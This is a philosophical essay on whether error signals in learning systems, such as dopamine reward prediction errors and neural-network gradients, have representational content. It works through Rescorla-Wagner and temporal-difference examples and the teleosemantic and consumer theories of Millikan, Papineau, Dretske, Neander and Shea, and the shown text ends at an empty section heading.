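# When an internal signal represents error: consumer and teleosemantic criteria

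## Error signals and the question of what they represent

An error signal is an internal quantity that varies with the difference between what a system predicted or produced and what then happened or should have happened. In many models of learning, in brains and in machines, the system compares a guess with the outcome and uses the error signal to determine how much to change its settings. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether this signal is a representation, meaning a state that is about something and can be true or false of it, or only a number passed from one operation to the next. The main criteria for deciding come from two related families of theory. Teleosemantics holds that what a signal is about depends on the function that evolution, learning or design has given it, while consumer semantics holds that it depends on the downstream mechanism that uses the signal.

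### Two learners in numbers

Suppose an animal, or a program, is learning how much reward follows a tone. It stores the expected reward as a single number, currently 0.5. The tone sounds and a reward of 1 arrives. The reward prediction error, usually written δ (delta), is the received reward minus the expected reward, which here is 0.5. Because one trial may be a fluke, the learner moves its estimate only part of the way toward 1. It multiplies δ by a learning rate, here 0.1, and adds the product to the old estimate, giving 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the same reward comes again, δ is 0.45 and the estimate rises to 0.595. The errors shrink as the estimate nears 1. If no reward had come on the first trial, δ would have been −0.5 and the estimate would have dropped to 0.45.

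Rescorla and Wagner proposed this rule in 1972 to account for classical conditioning, and the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* works through what it explains. If a tone already predicts a reward of 1 and is then paired with a light, the animal learns almost nothing about the light, because the prediction is already right and δ is close to 0. If the tone and light have each separately come to predict 1, an animal that meets them together adds the two predictions and expects 2. It receives 1, so δ is −1, and its expectations for both cues fall even though it was rewarded. The error for the same reward can therefore be +0.5, 0 or −1, depending on what the learner expected.

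The other learner is a neural network with a single weight. It multiplies its input by an adjustable number w, which starts at 0.5. Given an input of 2, it produces an output of 1, while the target, the output its designer wants, is 3. The loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is half the squared error, ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The training procedure then computes the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss would change with small changes in each weight. Here the list has one entry, output minus target, times the input, or (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. Raising w slightly, to 0.51, confirms this, since the output becomes 1.02 and the loss 1.9602, a drop of about 0.04, or four times the increase in w. A negative gradient means that raising w lowers the loss, so the procedure subtracts a tenth of the gradient from w, giving 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The output is now 1.8, and the loss has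 fallen from 2 to 0.72.

*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* shows that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is gradient descent on a squared error. When the input is fixed at 1, the gradient of half that squared error is the prediction error δ with its sign reversed. In general, though, the gradient depends on the size of the input as well as the size of the error. An output that falls 4 short on an input of 1 gives a gradient of −4, and so does an output that falls 8 short on an input of 0.5. The size of the error therefore can't be worked out from the gradient alone, which matters when asking what the gradient might represent.

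Rewards often come late, after a string of events that foretell them. Temporal-difference learning extends the reward learner to such cases with the formula

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner was just in, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received on that step. V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's current estimates of each situation's value, meaning all the reward to come from it, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, no reward arrives, and V(s′) is 0.8. With γ at 0.9, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The error is positive although the learner has received nothing, because its prospects have improved. A positive δ raises V(s) and a negative one lowers it. If γ is 0, the formula becomes r − V(s), the error of the reward learner above. It will matter later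 that the rule corrects V(s) partly by using V(s′), which is also the learner's own estimate.

Both learners compute an error. Whether either of them represents one is a further question, and the arithmetic does not settle it.

### Computed, correlated, represented

Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, writes that midbrain dopamine neurons "code" reward prediction errors. The verb is clear enough for most laboratory purposes, but it can cover at least three claims that scientists rarely need to separate. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the next.

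The weakest claim is that the system computes the error. This need not mean that an internal state holds the result. The reward learner's rule is algebraically the same as "take nine tenths of the old estimate and add a tenth of the reward", which gives 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. A machine built to follow that recipe goes through the same sequence of estimates, but it never contains the number 0.5 as the difference between reward and expectation. So learning as if by δ does not show that a system has a state for δ.

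A different claim is that some state correlates with the error, so that someone who knew the state could predict the error better than chance. Such correlations are easy to find. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a usage, fairly common in machine learning, on which any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it. On that usage, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. If the reward is always 1, the reward learner's error is always 1 minus its stored estimate, so the two correlate perfectly. An estimate of 0.55, for example, goes with an error of 0.45. On the same usage, the estimate of reward would therefore represent the error in that estimate, which seems implausible. Baker and colleagues think the usage serves some kinds of research well, but they grant that it gives no clear answer to what in particular a state represents.

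The stronger claim at issue here is that a state has the error as its content. A vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and its content is what it is about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the letters "barn", which mean a farm building in English and "child" in Swedish. The vehicle is the same but the content differs, so inspecting the letters more closely will never reveal what they mean. In the reward learner, the vehicle would be whatever state holds the value 0.5 after the subtraction and before the update, such as a voltage in a chip or a burst of firing in a brain. A candidate for its content is *reward exceeded expectation by 0.5*. Predictive processing is a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and it posits error signals. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural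 Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, defend the view that these signals have a content of this general form, that a prediction was off by a certain amount.

A state with content has a correctness condition, the way things must be for the state to be correct. The standard example is the dance by which a honeybee directs others to food. In the version in Shea (2024), *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, a dance signals to other bees that they can expect nectar 250 metres away, towards the sun. The dance is correct if they would find nectar there and incorrect otherwise. A state whose content does not match the facts misrepresents them. A state can also have the content of an instruction, such as *raise the estimate*. It then has a satisfaction condition, which the system meets or fails to meet by what it does next.

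An inaccurate prediction is easy to confuse with a false error signal. If the learner expects a reward of 0.5 and receives 1, its prediction is inaccurate, but an error signal (δ) of 0.5 is correct. If the reward matches the expectation but a fault in the circuit sets δ to 0.5 anyway, the prediction is accurate and the signal is false. Only in the second case does the error signal misrepresent, and a theory on which δ has content must account for that case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything.

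The same entry separates two tasks for a theory of content, which are to explain why a state counts as a representation at all and why it has the particular content it does. Shea prefers to tackle them together, reasoning that an account of why a state means something in particular will also explain why it means anything. The distinction matters for error signals because people who agree that δ represents something can still disagree about what it represents.

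### Why correlation leaves no room for a false signal

On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever regularly causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this theory and credits it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Joan has a kind of belief that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. Joan seems mistaken. But if the content is whatever causes beliefs of that kind, then the content is *a cat or a small fox*, and her belief is true. The same reasoning would make every apparent error true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

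The faulty reward learner has the same difficulty. If surges in the power supply occasionally push δ to 0.5 when nothing unexpected has happened, the condition that holds every time δ is 0.5 is *reward beat expectation by 0.5, or there was a surge*. If that is the signal's content, the signal is always correct, and the engineer who calls it faulty is mistaken. The philosopher Fred Dretske made this point by distinguishing representation, which can be false, from what he called indication, which can't be, because a state indicates a condition only if the condition actually holds.

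Loosening the requirement does not obviously help. If a state represents every condition it makes more likely, it has far too many contents. A high δ makes it more likely that the reward was large, that the expectation was low, that the estimate needs raising, and that current has just flowed through a certain wire. Choosing the strongest correlation does not solve the problem either, because, as Shea points out, a neural state usually correlates most strongly with its immediate neighbours in the brain but often represents something in the outside world.

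The claim that correlation leaves no room for error needs a qualification. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested eight theories that fix content by causes and probabilities alone, along with 240 hybrids of them, and some of these allow misrepresentation. One of the eight identifies a state's content with the condition that makes the state most probable. Suppose an unexpectedly large reward produces the signal 90% of the time and a surge produces it 30% of the time. The probability of the signal given "reward or surge" then falls between those figures, so the theory makes the reward the content, and signals caused by surges are false, as they should be. But the current arriving at the last stage of the circuit produces the signal, say, 98% of the time, so by the same rule the signal is about the current and not the reward. None of the theories that Roche and Sober tested could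 both exclude the disjunction and make the content the distant cause instead of the nearby one. They do not claim to have shown that correlation could never be enough.

Baker and colleagues consider a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches to the left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where they are. Yet the wearer's visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Something similar happens if an engineer reverses a connection in the reward learner, so that the update receives −0.5 whenever the difference is +0.5. The reversed signal correlates with the error just as strongly as the original did, but with the reward at 1, the estimate now goes from 0.5 to 0.45 and then to 0.395, away from the correct value. We could describe −0.5 as a false report, or as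 a true report in a code that the update step decodes incorrectly. Measuring correlations cannot settle which description is right, because both are consistent with the same correlations. The descriptions differ over what the signal is for and what the part of the system that receives it does with it, which teleosemantic and consumer theories take into account.

### What depends on the answer

Whether an error signal has content matters partly because content could help explain behaviour. Shea argues that people explain successful behaviour by correct representation and failed behaviour by misrepresentation, and he counts learning from dopamine signals among the cases a theory of content has to handle. Suppose a fault adds 0.2 to every δ. With rewards of 1, the estimate climbs to 1.2 and stays there, because the true difference of −0.2 then cancels the fault. If δ is a representation, we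 can explain why learning stopped at the wrong value by saying that the signal falsely represented reward as matching expectation. A sceptic will reply that the arithmetic already explains this, and that calling the signal false only adds a label. The sceptic has a point about this simple example, but it is harder to say whether the reply also holds for brains and large networks.

The other reason comes from theories of valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. An error signal has a sign and a size, as pleasure and displeasure seem to, and several theorists have proposed a close link. Berg goes furthest in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, holding that valence "just is goal-relative prediction error". If computing such an error is enough for valence, even the one-weight network looks like a candidate. If the system must also represent the error, most of the simple cases may not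 qualify. The question also matters morally. As Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?*, many philosophers hold that a being with conscious valenced states has interests that others ought to consider, and researchers have begun to look for states with the same functional role in language models.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) discusses other, related accounts on which valence tracks how fast a system reduces its prediction error, relative to the rate it expected. For these accounts, the difference between what a system computes and what an observer can compute about it matters even in the simplest case. Over three trials, the reward learner's errors are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. An observer can calculate how fast they are falling, but the learner keeps no record of its earlier errors and has no state that holds the rate.

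## How use by a consumer gives a signal content

Consumer semantics offers a way to decide whether the reversed signal in the reward learner is false or the update step is misreading it. Its main source is the work of the philosopher Ruth Millikan, beginning with her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. On her account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every representation passes from a producer, the mechanism that makes it, to at least one consumer, a mechanism that uses it to guide its own activity. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together, an arrangement other writers call a sender-receiver system. The signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to perform its function in the way such responses did in the past.

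### Functions and the Normal way of performing them

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says that, roughly, an item can have a proper function in either of two ways. It has a function directly if it is a copy of earlier items and exists partly because they had a certain effect. Today's hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. An item can also derive a function from the device that made it, if that device has a function and normally performs it by making items of this sort. In one of Millikan's examples, selection gave the mechanisms in an octopus's skin the function of hiding it. The pattern they produce when the octopus is on a particular patch of seabed therefore has the function of hiding it there, even if no octopus has had that pattern before.

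On both branches, an item's function depends on its history, not on what it can do now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that never opens a can still has the function of opening cans. Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that misrepresentation should be explained by the same theory of function that explains malfunction. The theory can therefore allow for false signals, which simple causal theories could not.

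In Millikan's terminology, a Normal explanation describes how things of a kind performed their function on the occasions when they did so. She capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual". Artiga gives the example of sperm in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Hardly any sperm ever meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition because there was one whenever sperm performed their function. Artiga uses the least detailed explanation that is sufficient. For a heart, this includes a supply of oxygen but not where the oxygen came from.

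### From alarm calls to error signals

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses these calls to show how the theory assigns content. The monkey that gives the eagle call is its producer, and the monkeys that hear it are its consumers. Looking up became the response because it helped earlier vervets escape, which it did only when an eagle was near. So the call means that an eagle is near, whatever usually causes it. Papineau imagines monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. Those calls would be false even though they were the majority, because looking up at a cloud achieves nothing. Such a system could still evolve, since looking up needlessly does little harm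 compared with missing an eagle, which can be fatal.

Escaping from eagles also required oxygen and gravity, but nobody thinks the call means that there is oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* suggest that in basic cases the content includes only conditions that Normally vary with the signal, which excludes oxygen because it is present whether or not a monkey calls.

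The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. Papineau supposes that each vervet has three kinds of brain state, which its visual system produces and its motor system consumes. The same reasoning gives these states the same three contents. An error signal inside a learner is another such case. To apply the account to it, we have to find five things.

| What to find | Eagle call | Error signal (δ) in the reward learner |
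|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The sound | The state that holds the result of the subtraction |
| Producer | The monkey that calls | The subtraction step |
| Consumer | The monkeys that hear the call | The update step |
| Shared function | Escaping from predators | Bringing the stored estimate into line with the rewards that follow the tone |
| Success-explaining condition | An eagle is near | The reward exceeded the expectation by that amount |

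A system can fail at any row. The machine that follows the nine-tenths recipe has no vehicle for the error. If an engineer adds a screen that shows δ, the machine has a vehicle but still no consumer of its own.

With the reversed connection, a signal of −0.5 is false if the learner's makers built the update step to raise the estimate when the signal is positive. The signal then produces a response that is useful only when the reward fell short of the expectation, but the reward exceeded it. If the makers had built both steps to use the opposite sign from the start, −0.5 would mean that the reward exceeded the expectation by 0.5, and the signal would be true.

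In Millikan's theory, a signal belongs to a set, and a mapping rule pairs each member of the set with a state of affairs, so that differences between signals match differences in what they represent. For the reward learner's δ, the rule pairs each number with a gap of that size. The consumer's success does not fix this rule completely. If every δ were twice as large, the estimate would still approach the right value, in steps of a fifth of the gap instead of a tenth. The update step would fail, however, if δ had the wrong sign or differed from zero when the gap was zero. The scale has to come from the correspondence that held during past successes, when a δ of 0.5 went with a gap of 0.5, and that correspondence depends on the producer too. Millikan rejects the common reading that consumers alone determine content, and her later work gives producers more weight.

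### What other theories would look for

Papineau's own formula is close to Millikan's. A consumer responds to a signal with some behaviour to achieve an end, and the signal represents the condition that ensures the behaviour achieves that end. The end is the most immediate effect that the consumer exists to produce. A heart's specific function, for example, is to pump, not to keep the animal alive, since the animal can die of lung failure while its heart works perfectly. This helps with error signals because the update step's end is then an accurate estimate, whether or not accuracy benefits the animal.

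The word "ensures" causes a problem, though. Suppose a reward of 1 follows the tone on half the trials and nothing follows on the rest, and the estimate is already at its ideal value of 0.5. The next δ will be +0.5 or −0.5, and either will correctly report what has just happened. Yet the update will move the estimate away from 0.5, to 0.55 or 0.45, because updating helps only over many trials. *Reward exceeded expectation by 0.5* therefore does not ensure success, and Papineau's formula seems to favour a rival content such as *the estimate is too low*. Millikan asks for the condition that explains past successes, which is easier to reconcile with a report about the reward. In his earlier work, Papineau derived the contents of beliefs from the desires they serve, and he doubted whether creatures without beliefs and desires had states with determinate content at all. On that version, an error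 signal in a simple animal would probably have no determinate content.

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He worried about certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. Their magnets could be misrepresenting where the sediment is or correctly representing the local magnetic field, and selection seems to fit both descriptions equally well. In 1986 Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that learning recruits the state to indicate that thing and not any fixed list of cues. An inborn error signal would fail this test however well it tracked the error, because learning never recruited it. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement for content in general, but he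 kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

Karen Neander based a signal's content on the system that produces it rather than the one that uses it. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal means that there is frog food, because snapping helped only when there was food. On Neander's theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sensory system represents what it was selected for responding to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrition, so the signal means that there is something small, dark and moving. Neander adds a condition so that the content is not just the light, which is the nearest cause. If the system responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it, the content is the object.

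Neander meant the theory for sensory and perceptual states, so applying it to an error signal extends it. Suppose an animal's learning system detects reward by sweetness, and the animal tastes a drink that is sweeter than expected but sweetened only with saccharin, which has no calories. On the extended theory, the positive error signal is true because the drink was sweeter than expected. On Millikan's theory, the signal is probably false, because learning from sweetness helped the animal's ancestors only when the sweetness came with nourishment.

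In an early paper, Shea proposed to "add an input condition to teleosemantics", as Millikan quotes him in her reply. The condition is that a simple representation must carry correlational information, which means roughly that what it represents is more likely when the signal occurs. Suppose a learner's δ comes from a random number generator. Now and then the number happens to match the real gap, and the update improves the estimate. A theory based only on these successes might count the number as a representation, but the input condition excludes it. Millikan accepts that properly produced representations carry a kind of natural information, but she denies that producers have the function of carrying it. She compares this to the heart, which makes a thumping sound when it works well but does not have thumping as a function.

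Shea's 2018 theory no longer requires a clean division into producer and consumer, which suits brains, where it may be hard to say which region is the consumer. It begins with task functions, which are outcomes, such as movements and their results, that a system produces robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised or a designer intended. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely does. Internal states can then have content because the system exploits their relations to the environment, such as correlations, to produce the outcome. Since the theory is concerned with things a system does, a learner that revises a stored number and never acts on it would have no task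 function. If the number governs a choice between two levers, δ becomes a better candidate for having content, because its correlation with the reward gap helps explain how the system comes to choose the better lever.

### Where the error signal gets its own function

Most teleosemantic theories allow learning to confer functions. When an animal learns to press a lever for food, the state that makes it press acquires the function of getting food, because pressing has produced food before. But if an error signal drives that learning, as it does in the models discussed here, the signal cannot get its own function in the same way.

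The fault that adds 0.2 to every δ makes learning stop at 1.2 instead of 1. If the point at which learning stops set the standard for the signal, 1.2 would be the right estimate, the final signal of zero would be true, and we could not count the added 0.2 as a fault. To call the signal false, we need a standard that this learning did not create.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, finds a related gap in Dretske's account. A period of learning can give a system the function of responding to an indicator only if the system already has the causal machinery to respond to it.

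Evolution can supply the standard in animals. On Millikan's definition, the learning mechanism has its function directly, because earlier copies helped their owners to find food or avoid harm, and learned habits derive their functions from the mechanism. The mechanism's function does not depend on the functions of those habits, so the account is not circular. The error signal is part of the mechanism, and its function predates anything the individual has learned. Design can play the same part in a machine. On Shea's theory, a mechanism can also acquire a function by contributing to the survival of the system it belongs to. An error signal that had kept one animal alive by guiding its learning well could therefore have a function even without any ancestors. Where one learning process trains another, the outer process could also give the inner error signal a function, although the outer error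 signal would need its own source. All of these sources lie in the past, whereas Cameron Buckner's forward-looking theory appeals to how later learning would correct a state.

### Training, design and copying

Whether training a neural network can stand in for evolution depends partly on what counts as selection. In the standard case, some variants leave more copies than others. Gradient descent on the one-weight network involves no variants. It computes which way to move the weight and moves it from 0.5 to 0.9 without first trying 0.9. A procedure that made small random changes to the weight and kept those that lowered the loss would look much more like selection, and it could end at the same weight. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued for a looser notion of selection, on which retaining some things and not others is enough, even if nothing is copied. The random procedure easily meets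 this standard, but gradient descent meets it only if we can say that training retains a change because of what the change does.

There is a case for saying that training gives the parts of a network functions. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if Z results from its being there and it is there because it results in Z. He meant this to cover artefacts as well as organs, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formula needs repair because it also assigns functions to things that plainly have none. In a large network, training tends to strengthen a connection when greater strength would have lowered the loss on recent examples, and to weaken it when greater strength would have raised the loss. After training, the connection has its strength because of its effects on the loss, which is close to what Wright had in mind. Shea's theory avoids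 much of the dispute over whether training counts as selection, because learning can stabilise an outcome either way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren 2026) applies his view to large language models and argues that lacking an evolutionary past need not prevent them from having representations.

Even if gradient descent counts as selection, it gives functions to the trained network's weights and activations, not to the gradient, which is part of the process that shapes them. If the gradient has a function, that function comes from the people who wrote or chose the training program.

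For Millikan, a designer's intention is enough to give a device a function. Intentions have proper functions of their own, and what people make in carrying them out derives a function from them, even if it never works. Shea also accepts functions that come from design. One reservation is that the resulting content is borrowed from the designer's intentions. Teleosemantics aims to explain how anything comes to have content in the first place, and the functions that do this cannot depend on anyone's intentions. Borrowed content can still be true or false. A fuel gauge can be wrong, although it has the function of showing the fuel level only because its makers gave it one.

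A more awkward problem is that an engineer may want a network with a low loss but have no opinion about what the gradient is for. The other branch of Millikan's definition may help here. Programmers reuse routines for computing gradients largely because earlier copies trained networks successfully. A copy that exists for that reason has a function directly, whatever the engineer intends.

### A duplicate with no history

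In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accidental collision of particles producing an exact physical duplicate of him, known as Swampman. On a historical theory of function, Swampman's heart has no function. His midbrain neurons fire as Davidson's would when a reward exceeds expectation, and his behaviour changes as much afterwards, but on this theory their signals are neither true nor false.

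Millikan, who considers an accidental double of the reader, argues that feedback is only a mark of purpose, as the red of litmus paper is a mark of acidity. Complicated error-correcting mechanisms in the actual world all have the right sort of history, so finding one is excellent evidence of a function, but having a function doesn't consist in correcting errors. Some theorists have tried to ground purpose in feedback instead, and many people find it hard to believe that a circuit which corrects its own errors could lack a purpose, whatever its origin.

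Papineau responds that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature cannot refute it. Bence Nanay drops the appeal to history and holds, roughly, that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view Swampman's error signals could have content immediately, though this account of function has met heavy criticism. Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing at first, but holds that his states can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This has an odd result for error signals, because Swampman's first lessons depend on signals that do not yet represent errors, although they play exactly the same role as later signals that do represent them.

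The historical view is hardest to accept when applied to feelings. If unpleasantness required a represented error, Swampman could burn his hand in his first minute and feel nothing unpleasant. Dretske was willing to deny that conscious experience depends only on a being's present physical state. Neander and Papineau instead deny that consciousness requires representation, so on their view Swampman could be conscious while representing nothing. Someone who holds that valence consists in representing an error cannot give that reply.

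The problem is seldom as sharp for ordinary machines. A copy of a trained network has a history, because people made it for what the original could do. An untrained network with random weights is more like Swampman, but the routine that will compute its gradients has its own history.

### Does the account presuppose a user of representations?

Wu has a more general objection, which applies even if there is no problem with the histories. Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that a state qualifies for a teleosemantic description only if it already belongs to an organised system that uses it to guide behaviour. For Wu, a theory of the origin of representation must also explain how such organised use first arose. Teleosemantics explains what a signal means once there is a consumer, but seems to assume that the consumer already exists.

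The reply depends on how little "use" requires. For Papineau, a consumer interprets a signal by acting in a way that suits some condition, and it need not think about that condition. Artiga defines a consumer as a system that takes the signal as input and has the selected function of producing some activity. Neither definition mentions content, but Artiga's mentions a function, so the explanation still has to start before there were functions. An early animal might have had cells that happened to release a chemical when food was more plentiful than usual, and the chemical might have happened to strengthen whichever connections were recently active. At this stage the arrangement has no function, the chemical represents nothing, and no part of the animal has to treat it as a sign of anything. If animals with this arrangement leave more offspring because the amount of the chemical matches the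 size of the surplus, then the cells and connections of their descendants have functions, and the chemical has content by Millikan's standard.

This answers the charge of circularity for signals as simple as δ, but it does less for the richer states that Wu wants explained. Wu requires, among other things, that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. The reward learner cannot check δ, and its update step adds a tenth of δ whatever its value. Millikan would say that the signal's history is enough to make it false, while Wu could reply that its being false makes no difference to how the learner uses it.

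In an older, similar dispute, Hutto and Myin, who defend a view of basic minds without content, objected that teleosemantics explains only a relation between cognitive states and the world that is poorer than content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, separate two demands in this objection: that content can be true or false, and that it is intensional, meaning roughly that it matters how a state picks out what it is about. They argue that the objection needs both demands to apply to teleosemantics. An error signal could meet the first demand by being true or false about the size of an error, even if it could pick out that error in only one way.

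## The reward prediction error as report and instruction

The strongest candidate for a represented error is the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which closely matches the reward prediction error, δ. Shea has argued that animals thereby represent errors in their own expectations. The match alone can't establish this, since a person's heart rate tracks their excitement without representing it. Shea also needs evidence that the brain uses the signal, and an explanation of why using it works.

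### The dopamine recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague published the classic findings in 1997. A 2014 post on the blog Common Currencies describes their best-known figure, which shows dopamine neurons firing in an awake monkey under three conditions. When a squirt of fruit juice arrived without a cue, the neurons fired in a burst just after the juice. When a familiar cue, such as a sound or a flash of light, came about a second before the juice, they fired after the cue and did not react to the juice. When the cue came but the juice did not, they fired after the cue, then fell below their background firing level when the juice was due.

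The temporal-difference formula produces errors with the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The learner's estimate of future reward is 1 once the cue appears and 0 at all other times, because the cue arrives without warning.

| Event | Dopamine firing | δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without a cue | Burst | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Cue appears | Burst | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
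| Juice arrives after the cue | No change | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| No juice after the cue | Dip | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

These results count against the once popular idea that dopamine simply registers reward or pleasure. If it did, the neurons should have fired at the expected juice and not at a cue that is not rewarding in itself. Later experiments, reviewed by Schultz, show that the same reward excites the neurons if the animal expected less and inhibits them if it expected more. If a reward comes late, firing dips at the moment it was due and rises when it arrives. There are rival accounts of what the neurons signal, but *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on newer experiments, concludes that the experiments support the temporal-difference account.

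Recordings cannot show what the signal does, so researchers have excited or inhibited dopamine neurons directly, often with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered cells. Schultz reports that monkeys and rodents repeat actions that lead to excitation, and that rodents avoid places and options that lead to inhibition. The neurons also begin to fire at a stimulus that regularly comes before the artificial excitation, and if the experimenter then leaves the excitation out, their firing dips at the time it was due.

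So a burst of dopamine firing seems able to teach an animal to expect something even when no surplus of reward caused the burst. But the animal may find the stimulation itself rewarding, in which case its brain could be computing an ordinary error about an unusual reward. Schultz takes the artificial bursts to mimic positive prediction errors, and the effective ones last about as long as natural ones, which lends his view some support.

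### From use to content

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, uses a simplified model in which an animal stores an expected reward for each action and receives any reward immediately. Suppose a rat expects a reward of 0.5 from the left lever and 0.6 from the right. The right lever gives 0.6, but the left gives 1. The rat mostly presses the right lever and occasionally tries the left. The first time it tries the left lever, δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the left lever reaches about 0.636 after three tries, which is higher than its estimate for the right. The rat then switches to the left lever, which gives the larger reward.

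Shea assumes that the stored estimates are themselves representations. Each represents how much reward an action brings on average, and the rat's choices tend to succeed when the estimates are about right. The next premise is that the dopamine signal affects choice by leading the brain to revise the estimate for the action just performed. The stimulation experiments bear on this premise.

The rat ended up at the better lever because its estimate for that lever rose, and raising the estimate was useful because the estimate was lower than the reward the lever had just delivered. If the same signal had occurred when the estimate was already right, the same revision would have made it wrong. The gap between the estimate and the feedback therefore explains why the revision led to success. On a teleosemantic theory, the signal represents that gap.

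In Shea's words, the signal's indicative content is that the animal's representation of the average reward for an action "differs from the current feedback, and by how much". Its imperative content is to revise that representation up or down in proportion to the difference. On the rat's first try, δ represents that *the estimate for the left lever is 0.5 below the reward just received*, and its imperative content is *raise that estimate in proportion*.

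This makes δ a metarepresentation by Shea's test, which a signal passes if the content of another representation figures in its correctness condition or its satisfaction condition. Shea treats passing the test as sufficient for metarepresentation, and he considers the test fairly stringent, since "it is not enough that M concerns another representation". In the Common Currencies post's example, someone who remarks that a dot-matrix printer produced a price tag is describing only the tag's form, while someone who remarks that the price is lower than it was last week is describing its content. The dopamine signal passes the test because its correctness depends on how much reward the estimate represents. If the rat had expected 1 on its first try, a δ of 0.5 would have been false.

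The case is unusually clear because the learning is model-free, meaning that the animal stores no information about why pressing a lever brings a reward. Pain and Mann point out that there is just one number for the expected reward of a given behaviour, and the error signal indicates that this number is inaccurate. They also note that researchers have found these signals in the brain, whereas the corresponding signals in predictive processing are still hypothetical.

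### Both at once

Millikan's 1995 paper explains how one signal can have both indicative and imperative content. She begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a grocery list that can serve as either a shopping list or an inventory. If the list does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan argues that some signals work in both ways at once, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call represents that there is food in a certain place and also directs her chicks to go there and eat, so they do not have to learn that there is food and then work out what to do.

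Millikan thinks such signals are more basic than pure descriptions or pure commands. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and it can use a pure command only by combining it with information about its situation. Both require at least simple practical inference, which a chick answering the food call does not need.

*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* sets out how the two kinds of content divide the work. For indicative content, the producer has the function of making a sign that matches some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its own job. For imperative content, the consumer has the function of making the world match the sign. In the reward learner, the subtraction step has the function of matching δ to the gap, and the update step has the function of changing the estimate to suit δ. The sign of δ gives the direction of both the gap and the revision,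 and its size gives the amount. A δ of −0.2, for example, goes with an estimate that is 0.2 too high and a fall of 0.02. (The estimate is too high here only relative to the latest reward.)

Dopamine neurons indicate the sign of the prediction error by firing above or below their background rate, and its size by how much the rate changes. Firing cannot drop below zero, so the rate can fall less than it can rise. Schultz notes that the dips last slightly longer than the bursts, which may partly compensate.

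The report concerns a gap that exists before the signal, and the instruction concerns a revision that comes after it, so one can succeed when the other fails. If a drug blocked the update step just after a correct δ of 0.5, the report would be true but the animal would not carry out the instruction. With the fault that adds 0.2 to every δ, the learner carries out every instruction although every report is false. Shea finds the same combination of report and instruction in the honeybee's dance, which represents where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

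### Would a command be enough?

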